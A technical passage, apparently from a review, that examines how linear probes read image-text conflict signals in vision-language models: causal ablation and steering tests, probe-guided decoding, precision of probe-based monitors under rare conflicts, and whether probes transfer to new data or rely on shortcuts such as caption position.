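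Readable information can therefore have little influence at the place where a probe reads it. After a swap in a middle layer, later layers can still attend to the normal picture's image tokens and overwrite the last token's count. The edited count may also affect the answer through those image tokens, without passing through the last token's earlier activations. A conflict signal at layer 10 could be just as readable and have just as little effect. The same swapping method could test this with a consistent pair and an inconsistent pair that share a caption, though the swap would transfer the picture's colour along with the conflict signal.

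*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) looks at when a misleading text prevails over the image. It converts the activation at each layer into word probabilities using the model's final output weights:

P(layer l) = softmax(W · h_l)

The paper applies this to Conflict-VQA, a set of 5,969 samples with both consistent and contradictory text. The set includes only images that the models can interpret correctly, so errors reflect how the models resolve the conflict. In many failures, the middle layers favour the image's answer and the last layers change it to the text's. Across the models, 85% of failures shifted towards the text and 89% of successes shifted towards the image.

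The paper's remedy, Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding, needs no additional training and restores a confident image-based answer when later layers suppress it. It relies on the two candidate answers, not on a separate conflict signal. The paper's measurements also give some reason to doubt that conflict triggers the late change, because spikes in the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, appeared at the same layers with and without a conflict. The last layers may revise the prediction for every input, with the text determining the direction. Word probabilities from middle layers may also be unreliable, because the model's output weights were trained to read only the last layer.

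### Removing or adding the probe's direction

An experimenter can test more directly whether the model uses a conflict signal by changing the activation along the probe's weight vector w. To remove the signal, subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] · w

With the activation h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8) and weights w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) from the earlier example, w·h is 2.6 and w·w is 3.5. Subtracting 2.6/3.5 ≈ 0.74 times w from h gives h′ ≈ (0.09, 0.34, 0.43), and w·h′ = 0. Doing the same for every activation gives them all the same probe score, so the probe can no longer distinguish the pairs. The model then continues from h′, and the experimenter compares its answers with the original ones. Setting w·h to its average over the dataset is usually better than setting it to zero, because zero may be far outside its normal range.

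To strengthen the signal instead, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to h. The difference of means is often a better direction than w. In the earlier example, the activation is (s + y, s), where y marks a conflict and s is irrelevant, and the probe's weights are (1, −1). Adding (0.5, −0.5) raises the probe's score as much as a real conflict does, but it also lowers the second coordinate, which a real conflict doesn't do. If the model's answer changes, the lower second coordinate may be the reason.

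Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the experimenter should repeat the test with random directions. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given activation, so removing it changes almost nothing. The experimenter should therefore scale up the random change to the same length as the change along w. Random directions also mostly miss the parts of the activation that the model uses, so it is also worth removing directions for unrelated properties that a probe can read equally well, such as the position of the shape.

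The effect of removing the signal can also depend on the question. Answering "Do the picture and the caption agree?" requires a comparison, so removing a signal that the model uses to make that comparison should lower its accuracy. The model might be able to answer "What colour is the circle?" without comparing the two. If removal affected the first question but not the second, the model would be using the signal to report conflicts but not to resolve them. For the second question, the experimenter should measure the model's confidence as well as its answer, since the signal may affect only confidence.

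Removing a single direction may leave some of the signal behind. In the example, removing (1, −1) turns (s + y, s) into (s + y/2, s + y/2), which still depends slightly on whether there is a conflict. Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. They then measured how much worse the language model BERT predicted missing words after this removal than after removing the same number of random directions. The accuracy of a probe for a grammatical property did not predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

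The method has several limits, and some are especially serious for conflicts:

- Repeated removal can destroy other information. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0). The activation has lost s as well as y, so a change in the answer wouldn't show that the model had used the conflict signal.
- Only linear information disappears. If the picture's colour and the caption's colour remain, the next MLP can compute the mismatch again. The experimenter would have to remove the signal at every later layer, and perhaps at every token where it appears.
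- The modified activations may be unlike anything the model normally computes, and matched random directions control for this only partly.
- A lack of effect is ambiguous, because the model may have a second copy of the signal in a form that the linear probes missed.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the probe differently in causal tests, to measure whether an intervention changes detection. Such tests could identify the components that produce the signal, but would not show that later components use it.

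### Steering and probe-guided decoding

Tang and colleagues tried two interventions based on conflict signals in their three reasoning models. The first, steering, adds a direction to the activation at the layer where their probes worked best. This direction is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of token, such as tokens without and with a conflict, scaled to length 1.

The second, probe-guided decoding, takes the model's five most likely next tokens and runs the model one step ahead for each. The probe estimates the probability P₀ that the resulting activation has no conflict, and the decoder chooses the token with the highest value of

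(1 − α) · ln p + α · P₀

where p is the model's own probability for the token and α is 0.6. Suppose "red" has p = 0.5 and P₀ = 0.2, while "blue" has p = 0.3 and P₀ = 0.9. The scores are −0.16 and 0.06, so the decoder chooses "blue", although the model considers "red" more likely. With this α, the probe can promote a token that is up to about 4.5 times less likely than its rival.

Tang and colleagues report that interventions reduced conflict by up to 80%. The table shows the percentage of tokens labelled as conflicts for the two most different models.

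| Type of conflict | R1-Onevision, unmodified | R1-Onevision, steering | R1-Onevision, probe-guided | Llama, unmodified | Llama, steering | Llama, probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-prior | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Vision-text | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Prior-text | 15 | 20 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

The 80% reduction is a fall in the conflict rate from 10% to 2%, as labelled by the same probe that guided the decoding. The decoder selects tokens that the probe rates as free of conflict, so the measured rate will tend to fall whatever the probe actually detects. If the probe had learned to detect commas, the decoder would avoid commas and the measured rate would still fall. The researchers also used the probe's scores on 10% of the test data to tune the strength of the interventions. An appendix gives a 67% reduction for Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the near-identical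 rates in the table.

Probe-guided decoding showed a more modest benefit when a separate language model judged the finished responses. The judge extracted claims from the responses and checked them against the picture, the text or general knowledge. Probe-guided decoding increased the share of supported claims and reduced obvious errors by about 30% when the goal was to follow the reliable source. However, the judge does much the same job as the GPT-5 annotations that trained the probe, so the probe may have learned what such a judge marks as wrong.

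Probe-guided decoding does not test whether the model uses the conflict signal, because it leaves the activations unchanged and uses an outside classifier to choose between tokens. It could work equally well even if no later layer used the signal. Visual contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more likely when the model is given the image, raised the share of supported claims by 15% on vision-prior conflicts without using a conflict probe.

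Steering can test whether the model uses the signal because it changes what later layers receive. Its effects were small and inconsistent, and in Llama it slightly increased all three conflict rates. The steering may have been too weak, so these results aren't good evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. An activation with 3,584 coordinates of typical size 1 has a length of about 60, so adding a vector of length 1 would barely change it. The reported comparisons are with the unmodified model and the other interventions, not with random directions, so even a clear effect would have been hard to attribute to the conflict direction.

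Tang and colleagues also tried to make the models follow the unreliable source, but mostly failed. They infer that models have a stable preference that is easy to reinforce and hard to reverse. For probe-guided decoding, the labels offer a simpler explanation. Two of the three conflict labels mark mistakes, so favouring tokens with a high P₀ favours true claims. This helps only when the experimenter wants the model to follow the accurate source.

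A steering direction can also represent which input the model relies on, rather than whether the inputs conflict. One comparison method in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) presents each example twice, once with an instruction to rely on the image and once with an instruction to rely on the text. It estimates a preference direction from the activations at the last prompt token and adds that direction while the model answers. The CLEVR-CONFLICT study also reports a vector that can push answers towards either the image or the text. Such vectors can let an experimenter control how the model resolves a conflict, but they may be unrelated to the signal that a conflict probe reads.

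### How much encoded evidence goes unused

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied a related question about ordinary errors. A VLM that gives the wrong colour for a traffic light may have failed to encode the colour, or may have encoded it but failed to use it. The researchers wanted to find μ, the share of errors of the second kind. A probe can only estimate μ, because it may miss evidence that is present or falsely detect evidence that is absent.

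Their probe converts the activations of image tokens into rankings of words and checks how highly the correct word ranks against alternatives, such as "red" against other colours. A logistic regression combines the results from all layers. The probe counts the evidence as present only if a separate check also finds evidence that the model has located the right object. On 6,074 photographs and questions about colour, material and shape, the probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

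To account for the probe's own mistakes, they altered the pictures without changing the correct answer. One alteration obscures the object and the other highlights it. Suppose the probe detects the evidence in 80% of errors, fails to detect it in 95% after blurring the object, and detects it in 92% after highlighting the object. The 20% of errors without a detection are a mixture of two groups:

0.20 = (miss rate when evidence is encoded) · μ + (non-detection rate when it is not) · (1 − μ)

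The first term can't be negative. If the non-detection rate in the second term is at least the 95% seen after blurring, then 0.20 ≥ 0.95 · (1 − μ), so μ is at least 1 − 0.20/0.95, or about 79%. The detections can be divided in the same way:

0.80 = (detection rate when evidence is encoded) · μ + (false detection rate) · (1 − μ)

If the first rate is at least 92%, the rate seen after highlighting, then 0.80 ≥ 0.92 · μ, so μ is at most 0.80/0.92, or about 87%.

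The study obscured the object with noise and highlighted it by blurring its surroundings. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These imply that, after the noise was added, the probe failed to find the evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. The upper bounds are less informative because highlighting the object only slightly increased detection.

The bounds depend on what Veikherman and colleagues call the probe-dominance assumption. They assume that when the evidence is encoded, the probe detects it at least as often as it does after highlighting, and that when the evidence is absent, the probe fails to detect it at least as often as it does after the noise. They can't check this directly because nobody knows in which errors the evidence is encoded.

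The assumption could fail if the original pictures contain misleading cues that the noise removes. For example, the probe might output "green" for a plant because plants are usually green, even when the model hasn't encoded this plant's colour. If the probe correctly found no evidence in only 50% of such cases, instead of the 69% implied for LLaVA, the lower bound would fall from 77.5% to about 69%, so most of LLaVA's errors would still involve encoded evidence.

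The researchers also increased the model's attention to the object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference suggests that the probe detects information the model can use when it attends more to the object. But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the intervention requires knowing where the object is.

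These estimates concern visual evidence for the correct answer, not a signal that the image and text disagree, and the questions did not include misleading captions. To apply the method to conflict probes, researchers would need errors in which the model followed a false caption. They would also need to make the mismatch more or less obvious without removing it, such as by changing how vivid the blue of the circle is. They could then estimate how often the model encodes a conflict and still gives the wrong answer. In some of those cases, the signal may have influenced the model too little to change its answer, so researchers would need to combine the estimate with a causal test.

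## Whether a conflict probe works on new data

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using linear probes as conflict monitors. While the model processes an image and a caption, the monitor would compute w·h + b from one activation and raise an alarm if the result was above a threshold. This needs no extra forward pass and adds very little computation. For an activation with 3,584 coordinates, the probe does 3,584 multiplications, while a 7B model does several billion for each token. *HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a larger, nonlinear probe for predicting hallucinations adds only 10–15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time a full answer takes.

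Whoever runs the monitor needs access to the model's activations. This is easy with an open model, but customers of a closed model usually receive only its output.

The operator must also choose the threshold before seeing the inputs it will apply to. A threshold can become unsuitable for new data without any change in AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the logits for consistent pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of them. If a new style of caption raises the logits of both consistent and inconsistent pairs by 1, the AUC stays the same, but the threshold now flags 39% of consistent pairs. An operator who notices the new style can correct this by resetting the threshold on consistent pairs in that style, without any examples of conflict.

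### How many alarms would be correct

Even a well-calibrated monitor will raise mostly false alarms if conflicts are rare enough. The results from Tang and colleagues, who probed every token of a model's reasoning, allow a rough calculation. When R1-Onevision-7B responded to pictures with misleading descriptions, 2.16% of its tokens carried a conflict label. The linear probe found 87.3% of vision-text conflict tokens at a 10% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 tokens, this gives:

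- 2,160 conflict tokens, of which the probe flags about 1,886
- 97,840 other tokens, of which the probe flags 9,784

The share of flagged tokens that are true conflicts, called the precision, is

1,886 / (1,886 + 9,784) ≈ 16%

In a typical response of 791 tokens, the probe would correctly flag about 15 of 17 conflict tokens and wrongly flag 77 others, so about five in six flagged tokens would be false positives.

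The 16% is approximate because it combines rates from different sets of data. The 2.16% describes only the responses to misleading descriptions, while the recall and the false-positive rate come from test data that mixes all three types of conflict. Judging by the average lengths of the responses, vision-text conflicts make up about 1% of tokens in the mixed data, and the same calculation then gives a precision of about 8%. The 16% holds for misleading descriptions alone only if the false-positive rate there is also 10%. That rate may be higher, since a probe probably produces fewer false positives on data for the other two types of conflict.

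Precision would probably be even lower in ordinary use, because every input in Tang and colleagues' benchmark contains a conflict. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often conflicts occur in practice. If conflict tokens were ten times rarer, at 0.216% of all tokens, precision would be about 2%.

A stricter threshold would help, though it would also lower recall. At the original 2.16% and with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.9% for half the alarms to be correct. A monitor that flags a whole response if any token scores above the threshold needs a much lower rate. If false alarms were independent across tokens, the rate would have to be about 0.013% per token for 90% of conflict-free 791-token responses to raise no alarm. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the rate could be somewhat higher in practice,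 but 10% is far too high for this use.

### Why a high AUC can go with low precision

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how much a probe's apparent performance can depend on the measure used. Its linear probes were trained to detect approaching failure in robot control, not a conflict between image and text. OpenVLA is a 7B model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Mahato and Ren ran it on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17.

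A logistic probe used the MLP activation at layer 16 of 32, recorded at each step, to distinguish the last 15 or so steps before a failure from other steps in failed runs. Its AUROC was 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, which is about chance. But the probe's AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was only 0.352.

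AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 100%. AUC compares one positive example with one negative example at a time, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. Precision does depend on those numbers, because a large set of negatives can produce many false alarms even if only a small fraction of them score high.

A probe with a high AUC can still have low precision when positives are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps are close to a failure. An AUC of 0.972 means that, on average, 2.8% of the 970 negative steps, or about 27, score higher than a given positive step. If the threshold that catches half the positives also lets through 27 negatives, the probe raises 15 correct alarms and 27 false ones, a precision of about 36%. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the same calculation gives 250 correct alarms and about 14 false ones, a precision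 of about 95%.

A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on any data, but its AUPRC equals the share of positives, which is 0.03 in this example. An AUPRC of 0.352 can therefore be far better than guessing even if most alarms are false.

Mahato and Ren also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on runs with an undisturbed image. With this threshold, the layer-16 probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run. Some of these may have been justified, because 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs in the main experiment failed. But about 5% of steps in undisturbed runs score above such a threshold by design, so long runs will trigger warnings no matter how good the probe is.

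### Repeating an experiment and transferring a probe

A monitor's inputs will differ from its training data in several ways. The table shows which of these differences the studies of image-text conflict have tested with an already trained probe.

| What changes | What the studies did | Test of an already trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colours or objects | Nguyen and colleagues and Hua and colleagues held some out of training | Yes |
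| Phrasing | Hua and colleagues used several caption templates, without holding any out | None reported |
| Kind of conflict | Tang and colleagues trained each probe on three types together | None reported |
| Kind of image | Nguyen and colleagues used drawings and Hua and colleagues used photographs | None reported |
| Model | Hua and colleagues used four models and Tang and colleagues used three, with new probes for each | None reported |

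Only the first row is evidence that a conflict probe can work on new data. The probes in that row worked best on unseen objects in the middle layers, so a monitor should probably use a middle layer even if a later one is slightly more accurate on objects from the training data.

The results on photographs show that researchers can train a conflict probe for natural images, but not that a probe trained on coloured shapes would work on photographs. One test would be to apply the shape probe to the bird photographs in CUB-Color, where the captions also name a colour. Applying it to photographs whose captions name the wrong object would change both the kind of conflict and the kind of image, so if the probe failed, it would be harder to tell why.

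A probe trained on one vision-language model normally can't be used directly on another. Coordinate 100 in LLaVA-OneVision's activations has no particular relation to coordinate 100 in Qwen2.5-VL's, and the activations may differ in length. Monitoring a new model therefore normally requires training a new probe or first learning a mapping between the two models' activations. Success in several models shows that the training method works repeatedly, but each new model still requires labelled examples of conflicts.

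### How probes for other targets handle new data

The OpenVLA experiment comes closest to testing a new kind of conflict, though its target is robot failure. Mahato and Ren took the probes they had trained with the black rectangle and applied them, without retraining, to runs in which the camera image was displaced:

| Probe at layer 16 | AUC, black rectangle | AUC, displaced image | AUPRC, black rectangle | AUPRC, displaced image |
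|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.689 | 0.352 | 0.062 |
| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

The logistic probe's AUC fell by 28 points, while the difference-of-means probe's AUC hardly changed, so most of the logistic probe's advantage was specific to the runs with the rectangle. The logistic probe still did better than chance on displaced images, so it wasn't only detecting the rectangle. But it may have been responding to poor image quality in general or to how far the task had progressed.

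Even this test was fairly easy. The training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have benefited from the similarity between them. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures, so there was nothing for the probe to detect.

Kogilathota and colleagues tested more models but a narrower kind of transfer. They tried to predict hallucinations, where the model's answer contradicts the correct one or mentions something that isn't in the picture. They gave 10,000 questions from six benchmarks to eight VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to label the answers. They trained MLP probes, not linear ones, on activations recorded before the first word of the answer.

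Probes on the last token of the question, at the final layer, had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93 in seven of the eight models and 0.61 in the other, FastVLM-7B. The most informative layer was halfway through Molmo-7B but the last in Gemma-3-12B, so using a layer chosen for one model may make a probe less accurate on another.

The researchers split the combined data at random, so these probes were tested on new questions from the same benchmarks they were trained on. A probe can therefore gain accuracy by detecting the kind of question, because some kinds produce far more hallucinations than others. The hallucination rate was 46.9% for questions about video and the order of events but 6.9% for questions about reading text.

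Two results suggest that this happened to some extent. The average AUC across the eight models was 0.873 on all questions together, but it was lower within each of the eight subject areas, ranging from 0.456 to 0.863. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and Phi-4, the AUC was already 0.86 at the earliest language-model layer tested. So little processing is unlikely to reveal whether the model is about to misread the picture. Training the probe on five benchmarks and testing it on the sixth would show how much of the signal generalizes.

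The researchers also evaluated the probes as a way to decide when a model should decline to answer. They chose each probe's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In the seven better models, the probes caught 57–80% of hallucinations with a precision of 49–57%, so about half the refusals would have been unnecessary. For FastVLM-7B, the precision was 15%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure precision and recall. The best threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.4 between models, so a default of 0.5 would have been too high for all of them.

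### When a transfer test misses a shortcut

A detector can do well on several new datasets and still depend on a shortcut, if the shortcut works on all of them. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example among methods that detect objects a caption mentions but the picture lacks. Five of the seven methods studied compute a score from the model's activations or attention, two use only its output probabilities, and none is a trained probe.

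VLMs tend to hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, possibly because they mention large, obvious objects first. Across six models, a rule that looks only at an object's position relative to the caption's length had an average AUC of 80.5%, compared with 81.3% for the best of the seven methods.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods were using position by deleting all the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but kept the object in about the same place. For the two methods based on attention, 93% and 98% of the fall in the score came from the change in position. For two methods that compare a word's activations with the image's, the shares were 20% and 67%.

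They then replaced the picture with a blank grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A method that checks the caption against the picture should no longer work, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B the two attention methods did almost as well as before.

These methods still depended on position when the researchers used another dataset, other random seeds and ordinary rewordings of the prompt. This dependence became a problem only when the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier in the caption, and the attention methods' performance fell to near chance.

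How much a test on new phrasings shows depends on which phrasings it uses. The conflict probes that Tang and colleagues trained might also rely on a claim's position, so changing the order of the reasoning steps in the prompt would be a better test than rewording them.

Combining the methods worked better than using any one alone. A logistic regression on the position and all seven scores reached an AUPRC of 0.71 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 0.51 for position alone. The two output-based scores were the weakest methods individually, but adding them last still raised the AUPRC by 0.05. A conflict monitor might likewise benefit from using the model's output probabilities.

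### Asking the model instead

The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether the image and text agree. This needs no training data or access to activations, so it also works with closed models. However, the model has to generate extra text, and its answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, as they did with the altered street scenes.

None of the conflict-probe studies described here compares a probe with prompting, but *Dissecting Dissonance* (2024) gives some idea of how well prompting works. It tested six VLMs on contradictory inputs, and GPT-4V did far better than the rest. A prompt designed to make the model look for contradictions helped GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 more than asking for step-by-step reasoning did. On MMMU, a benchmark of ordinary questions with images, only 1.38% of replies wrongly mentioned a conflict.

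That rate is much lower than the 10% false-positive rate in the calculation above, but not comparable to it, because one is measured over whole replies and the other over tokens. The researchers also chose the probe's rate as the point at which to report recall. A false-alarm rate means little without the corresponding recall, since a model that never mentions a conflict has no false alarms.

For a fair comparison, an experimenter would test the probe and the model's own answers on the same pairs, preferably from a dataset that was not used to train the probe. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting contradictions between images and captions, would be a candidate because it changes objects and attributes in the captions and people have checked its test set. When the model is asked whether the image and caption agree, the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes" can serve as its conflict score.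 The experimenter could then set a threshold for each method that gives the same false-positive rate on consistent pairs, and compare recall. If the probe did no better than the model's own answers, its main advantage would be speed.
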